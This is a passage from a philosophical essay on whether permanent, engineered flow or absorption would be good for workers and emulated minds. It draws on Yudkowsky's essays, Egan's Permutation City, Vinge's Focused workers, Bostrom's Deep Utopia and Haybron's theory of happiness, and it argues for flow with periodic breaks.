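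Critics of absorbing technology reply that advice about the individual's role tends to suit whoever profits. The American Gaming Association, which represents casinos, argued in 2010 that the problem lay in the gamblers, not the machines. Schüll thinks addiction arises from the interaction between the two, but that designers bear more of the responsibility because they set the terms on which other people play. Dzero argues similarly that delivery companies can more easily pay badly because they advertise the work as freedom and fun. Neither is writing about Joe Kramer, but their argument applies to him, because his employer got an excellent welder without having to heat the building.

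Joe's enjoyment was still real, and he would have gained nothing by being bored until the heating arrived. The drivers also complicate the charge, because absorption hadn't made them content. Many were furious, yet they mostly pleaded with the companies and did not threaten to leave. Among the reviews by workers who felt they were losing money, 17.5 per cent contained a request to the company and fewer than 2 per cent an ultimatum. Dzero put reviews in this group because they complained with feeling, so the anger is no surprise, but the shortage of threats is more informative. For these workers, the danger was that they would keep working under bad conditions while knowing the conditions were bad.

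An owner of emulations could go further than either kind of employer. If the owner held a worker in flow directly, the engineer would produce her flow instead of the worker finding it herself, and her contentment would be no evidence about her conditions. Selection would leave each mind unaltered, so a copy of Joe would enjoy the plant as genuinely as Joe did. But the other welders, who disliked the job, were the ones likely to complain about the cold, so the manager of a plant staffed entirely by copies of Joe might never hear about it.

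## Thought experiments about absorption without end

Nobody has lived a lifetime of unbroken flow, so psychologists can't ask what it is like. Philosophers and novelists have imagined such lives instead. In an imagined case, we can keep the feeling the same and change one other thing, such as whether the challenge is real or whether the worker chose it, though we can't learn how an emulation would feel. If the life then seems worse, either something besides feeling matters or our reaction is mistaken.

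### Whether the challenge has to be real

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, published a series of essays in 2008 and 2009 on what would make a very long and comfortable life worth living. In one, machines do all the work while people play video games. The games take effort, so somebody writes software to help players through the hard parts. It would be simpler to make the games easy, and simplest to just show each player a victory screen. Few people would want to look at that screen forever, so having won can't be the whole point of playing.

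Some goals matter mainly for their result. Yudkowsky thinks that someone who has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer should buy one from a stranger who offers it for thirty dollars, because the patients matter more than her search. But a goal like that ends once she reaches it, so to fill an endless life she needs activities that are good to pursue as well as to complete.

He uses a race to explain what such an activity requires. The runner has to rely on her own skill and willpower, not press a button that makes her win. She needs real rivals and a real chance of losing. She also has to be conscious, so that somebody experiences the race. The race isn't spoiled if the laws of physics settle the result in advance, but it is if somebody has picked the winner.

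This condition has an odd consequence for a publisher that first tries out chapters on a copy of the proofreader. If the copy starts in the same state as her and reads the same words, it will catch and miss the same errors she will. If the publisher sends her only the chapters in which the copy caught every error, it has decided the outcome in advance, and her challenge is fake by Yudkowsky's standard. If it also sends chapters that absorbed the copy but in which the copy missed errors, her mistakes are still her own.

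A hedonist, who thinks that only the feel of an experience can make it good or bad for someone, would say that none of this matters to the proofreader. Two proofreaders could have mornings that feel exactly alike, even though one can miss errors and the publisher has fixed all of the other's results in advance. If neither ever finds out, it seems strange to call the second proofreader worse off because of a fact that never affects her.

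Yudkowsky answers that people want things besides their own states of mind. Someone can want the person she loves to be real and not a convincing chatbot, even if she could never tell the difference. A hedonist might dismiss this wish as a habit. Settling for fake victories usually leaves people worse off, so we learn to want real ones, and we still want them when we imagine a fake that does no harm. But pleasure can be explained in the same way. We presumably enjoy sugar because it helped our ancestors survive, and no hedonist concludes that the enjoyment is worthless.

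Yudkowsky's argument against passive bliss is weaker. He rejects it because he doesn't want to become a happy blob. That is a good reason for him to refuse the edit, but it doesn't show that the blob would be badly off, since the blob wouldn't mind being one.

### Peer and his table legs

In *Permutation City*, Egan (1994) imagines Peer, a software copy of a man called David Hawthorne, who can use a program he calls his exoself to alter any part of his mind, including what he wants. Early in the novel, Peer is climbing down a skyscraper that has no bottom. He has removed any desire for food, sleep, company or even a change of scenery, and the descent is "the purest joy he could imagine". His partner Kate has to interrupt him with urgent news, which he might otherwise have heard ten years late because he had set his threshold for interruptions so high.

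Thousands of years later he is at a lathe. He has made 162,329 table legs and can't imagine anything more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he was just as absorbed in higher mathematics, in writing more than three hundred comic operas, and in studying the brain for sixty-seven years. The exoself gives him a new passion at random intervals.

According to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, Peer engineers these passions because he is "terribly bored", but the scene at the lathe suggests almost the opposite. Kate complains that he finds everything fulfilling and never lets himself get bored and move on. He answers that she is dissatisfied most of the time, and that her choice to allow this is as deliberate and arbitrary as any of his.

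Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complex Novelty*, calls Peer's table legs "utterly horrifying". He could imagine carving one if it taught him something, but he would learn nothing from the 162,329th that he hadn't learned from the others. He compares this with a Rubik's Cube. A beginner can learn several deep ideas from the first cube, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone, but much less from a second cube or a larger one. Learning is fun, but it leaves less fun to be had from similar puzzles. Yudkowsky jokes that Peer could solve his problem by becoming too stupid to generalise, so that every leg was a new and exciting challenge. State restart has a similar effect on the proofreader, who forgets each chapter before starting the next.

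Several readers defended Peer. One pointed out that nobody forces him to carve. Another asked for respect for the pleasure of making things, whether or not they teach us anything, and noted that Yudkowsky wouldn't even carve the four legs needed for a table. A third imagined finding something crawling in the 89,402nd leg and having to revise a theory of table legs. Yudkowsky treats the table legs as a sign that Peer has run out of better things to do, but in the novel the exoself picks this pursuit at random, and Peer insists that he can always invent a new art or field of study.

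Peer's absorption seems better than one that somebody else imposed on him, partly because he kept a way out. He has set his exoself to leave a few things unchanged, including how much he cares about Kate. When she posts a message on his workshop noticeboard, he looks wistfully at his timber but goes to meet her. The way out is a small one, since they haven't met for almost ten years, but an owner would have had no reason to leave him even that. The publisher might well delete the proofreader's interest in her daughter as a distraction.

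It is less clear that choosing the absorption is valuable in itself. When Peer copies himself so that the copy can follow Kate into hiding, he expects the copy to agree at once. Instead it looks dazed and asks him to remind it why it is doing this. It recovers but insists on tossing a coin to decide which of them will go. A proofreader who agreed to let the publisher copy and edit her might likewise wake up as the copy and feel that someone else had made the decision.

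The proofreader might not know whether she had agreed to be absorbed. Peer at one point suspects that he has invented a reconciliation with Kate and hidden the evidence from himself. If memories can be edited this well, a publisher could give the proofreader a vivid memory of volunteering. Chosen and imposed absorption could then feel identical, and a hedonist would have to count them as equally good.

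Farnell (2000) raises a further problem in *Attempting Immortality*. By the end of the novel, Peer regards himself as an "endless series of people", joined only by a faint thread of memory. If he is right, the man who set up the exoself chose on behalf of later people who had no say. Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, describes how someone could reach permanent bliss gradually. On a bad day, you edit yourself to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less unappealing, so you edit a little more. You choose every edit, including a last one that the person who started would have refused.

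### Workers whom somebody else has focused

In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), the employer makes the choice. Walton (2011), in *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*, explains that a civilisation called the Emergents uses a virus to make people care about nothing but their speciality, which might be translation, piloting or designing parks. These "Focused" people keep working, and Walton calls them "unquestionably slaves". According to *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge*, people usually become experts through higher education and are then Focused so that others can exploit their expertise. The process can't always be reversed.

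| Case | Who chose the absorption | Way out | Who gains from the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer on the skyscraper | Peer | Kate can call him out | Nobody, though Peer enjoys it |
| Peer at the lathe | Peer, who lets the exoself pick the passion | He can leave, and the passion will change | Nobody, though Peer enjoys it |
| A Focused translator | The Emergents | A reversal that may not work | The Emergents |

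The Focused horrify readers more than Peer does, but the cases differ in many ways, and the horror may be a reaction to slavery that has little to do with absorption. Walton recalls that in online discussions after the book came out, many people said they would "absolutely" use Focus if it were voluntary and reversible.

The novel doesn't settle whether Focus feels good, because it never shows the world from inside a Focused mind. Readers see a great deal of Trixia, a Focused translator, through the eyes of the man who loves her. He thinks she is lost in her work. It turns out that she has been in contact with the aliens whose language she translates, and has plans of her own. This took Walton completely by surprise on first reading. The publisher might misjudge its proofreader in the same way, since steady output and a calm face would reveal little about what she felt or wanted.

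### What an owner deletes along with boredom

Peer and the Focused have both lost the ability to be bored with their work. Danckert (2023) reviews accounts on which boredom pushes people to look for something new to do. On these accounts, someone who can't leave her desk suffers from boredom and gains nothing from it, so removing it would be a kindness, at least until there was something better for her to do.

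Boredom may also matter because being interested is different from doing something that deserves interest. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, asks what people would do if machines could do everything better, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality" because nobody would need human effort. Feeling bored would be a minor problem there, since brain engineering could remove it. A *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, by the blogger who reviewed Hanson's book, raises a different problem, which is that utopians could feel happy and full of meaning while having nothing in their lives to justify those feelings.

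It is hard to say what deserves interest. Bostrom spends many pages of *Deep Utopia* (2024) on whether very long lives and enormous populations would exhaust what is interesting, and the reviewer at Bayesian Investor finished mainly convinced that they were confused. Another answer Bostrom considers, according to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, is a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs you, and no one else, to do something. The book is written as a series of lectures, and a fictional dean stops the last one before Bostrom can reveal the meaning of life.

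The proofreader is better off than Bostrom's utopians in one way, because somebody needs her work. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Bostrom compares necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. Her work would give her that structure if the errors were real, but not if the publisher had planted them to keep her absorbed. Even so, a challenge doesn't have to be necessary to be worth taking up. The Economist notes that interest in chess has grown since a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

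But useful work isn't enough for a full life. In an earlier passage that Sotala quotes, Bostrom fears a future of nothing but "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", without humour, love, friendship, parenting or art. He thinks such a world would be radically impoverished even if the workers were conscious. Permanent flow would make the work absorbing, which a hedonist would consider a huge improvement, but it wouldn't bring back any of the things Bostrom lists as missing.

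Yudkowsky (2009), in *In Praise of Boredom*, argues that people value novelty for its own sake. Evolution may have made us explore because exploring was useful, but now we want to explore anyway. The novelty people want is in activities that still have something to teach. These lie between activities nobody should get bored with, such as breathing or thinking in general, and trivial changes, such as recolouring a few pixels, that don't make a video game new. Peer jokes that if he ever ran out of ideas, he could contemplate the number one for a hundred years, then the number two, and so on for ever. That would be a dreadful way to spend eternity, even though he would never repeat himself.

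Yudkowsky imagines aliens who have no taste for variety and play the most exciting level of their best game again and again. The first reader to comment wondered if the taste was Yudkowsky's rather than humanity's, since plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way for years. Another reader observed that interest recovers with time, so strawberries every six months may stay about as good as ever. If that is right, people need variety partly to keep their pleasures fresh, and an edit that kept them fresh directly would remove that reason for it. This leaves open whether variety is good for someone who doesn't need it and never notices that it is missing.

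### Running the same morning again

Suppose an owner who cares only about the proofreader's welfare saves her state at the start of a wonderful forty minutes and runs exactly the same forty minutes a thousand times. On one view, this does her a thousand times as much good as running them once. On another, the repeats add nothing, because that experience has already happened.

The second view is very hard to believe when the repeated experience is suffering. In Egan's novel, according to SuperSummary, Thomas Riemann relives variations of a murder in an endless loop. If exact repeats counted for nothing, an owner who had already run somebody's worst hour once could run it a million more times without doing further harm.

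Someone could reply that each moment of agony is bad whatever happens elsewhere, whereas a good life needs different good things. This is consistent, but if an exact repeat is worthless and a new experience counts in full, then moving one comma on the page would restore the value of the whole morning. To avoid this, the defender of variety could let the value fall gradually as experiences become more alike. Suppose each near-repeat is worth half as much as the one before. The total is then 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, so a thousand mornings together are worth less than twice as much as the first.

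But on the thousandth run, the proofreader enjoys the page just as much as on the first. Suppose the owner could instead give her a duller chapter that she had never read. According to the halving rule, the owner should do this for her sake, even though she would enjoy it less and would never know she had been spared a repeat. That seems to show more concern for variety than for her.

A defender of variety can answer that we should judge whole lives, not single runs. A parent whose child would happily watch the same cartoon every day still wants the child to see other things. This is convincing for the child, because the child will remember those other things and grow up with them. But the restarted proofreader takes nothing from one run into the next, so variety in one run can't enrich another. Her thousand mornings seem more like a thousand short continuations of the same earlier life than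 like one monotonous life.

If so, each repeat probably adds as much welfare as the first. State restart still deprives her of any future beyond the forty minutes, whether the next run contains the same page or a new one.

Variety matters more under task arrangement, because the proofreader then lives through all the chapters as one continuous person. Two such lives could be equally enjoyable at every minute, even if in one she only corrects commas and in the other she also has music, hay-cutting, friends and an occasional argument. Most people would probably choose the second for someone they loved. The hedonist will say that they are failing to imagine a person who enjoys commas that much, and are imagining the boredom they would feel themselves. That may be part of the reason, but people who fully accept that she would never be bored can still want more for her than correcting commas,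 and the hedonist has no argument that this wish must be a mistake.

### Whether somebody has to notice

Because people in flow don't think about themselves, a proofreader whose flow never ended would never consider whether her life was going well. According to some theories, being happy means being satisfied with your life when you consider it, so she couldn't be happy.

Peer's skyscraper is a good reason to doubt those theories. He remembers an immensely long descent, but he has been on the wall for only seven minutes, and the exoself supplied the rest as false memories. It seems obvious that he has had only seven minutes of joy. If looking back with satisfaction were what made a life good, the false memories would be as good as a real descent, and the publisher could save computing time by giving the proofreader memories of flow without ever running her.

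In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Haybron argues that happiness is a person's overall emotional condition. On his account, people can be happy without noticing. He divides happiness into attunement, engagement and endorsement. Attunement means feeling settled and secure, without anxiety. Engagement includes energy, interest and flow. Endorsement covers feelings such as joy and cheerfulness, and is closest to the popular idea of happiness.

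On this view, permanent flow would provide an important part of happiness, but not all of it. An absorbed proofreader would be thoroughly engaged without having to reflect on it. She could still be tense, as in the anxious fixation Bostrom described, and whether she would feel joy depends on whether flow is pleasant at the time, which is disputed. Haybron also counts a person's tendency to fall into certain moods as part of her emotional condition. So if the publisher copied the proofreader the day after her mother's funeral, the copy might not be happy even while the work was going well.

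Small children are evidence that a life can be good without self-examination. A toddler building a tower is having a good afternoon, though she has no opinion about her life. The best reply is that adults can lose something a toddler doesn't yet have. The philosopher Thomas Nagel describes an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented baby. We think something terrible has happened to him, even though he doesn't mind.

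The proofreader is an intermediate case. Her intelligence is intact and in use, but she never applies it to her own life. An hour of this would do her no harm, and everybody spends many hours this way, but permanent absorption would prevent her from ever deciding that she had read enough military history, forgiving her brother, or realising that she would like to write a book herself. A hedonist would count these as losses only if they would have made her feel better, but many people would count them anyway, because they are part of running one's own life.

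If the harm of permanent flow comes from never stepping back to examine one's life, doing so occasionally would prevent most of it. A person would need to do it only often enough to change her life.

### Flow with a way out

The obvious alternative to permanent flow is flow that the proofreader can enter and leave when she likes. Being free to leave isn't quite enough, because people in flow don't think about leaving, and someone who had lost her taste for variety would have no reason to. Peer left the lathe because he had kept an interest outside it and a way for Kate to reach him. The proofreader would need something similar, so the program could bring her out of flow for ten minutes every hour, with her ordinary feelings intact, and let her decide whether to go back.

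Even by a hedonist's standard, some time out of flow would lower her welfare only slightly. Going by the survey averages in an earlier section, permanent flow at full strength might raise happiness from 5.07 to about 5.73 on a seven-point scale. If she spent a sixth of her time at the ordinary 5.07, her average would be 5.62, a loss of 0.11 points. During that time she could enjoy what she had just done, judge whether she wanted more of it, and notice if something had gone wrong.

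The last of these should interest the hedonist most. Suppose the edit might fail and leave her in a joyless fixation, at 3 on the same scale. Without breaks she would stay there, but with them she would soon discover the problem and go back to ordinary life at 5.07. The breaks then raise her expected happiness if the chance of failure is more than about one in twenty. The 3 is only a guess, but nobody could promise that a new edit to a human mind would fail less than one time in twenty.

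A determined hedonist can still prefer permanent flow in two cases. If the edit were known to be safe, breaks would reduce pleasure without any benefit. And for someone whose ordinary state is misery, such as the grieving proofreader, every break would hurt. The second case is serious, but it supports long absences from grief more than permanent ones, because her grief might ease and she could only discover this by coming out.

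If the proofreader is free to enter and leave flow, she might choose to stay in it forever, as Peer more or less did on the skyscraper. Forbidding that choice would limit the freedom that was supposed to make her better off. She could instead choose flow for a month at a time, deciding again after each month. That would give her nearly all the flow she wanted and leave her later self some say in whether to continue.

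Flow with a way out looks better for the worker than permanent flow on almost every view, but it may not last in a competitive market. Walton describes how voluntary Focus could become compulsory without a law. Some people use it to do better work, and soon employers will hire only those who agree to it. A proofreader who takes ten minutes off in every hour works five-sixths of the time, and the publisher could replace her with a copy of someone who has agreed to work without breaks.
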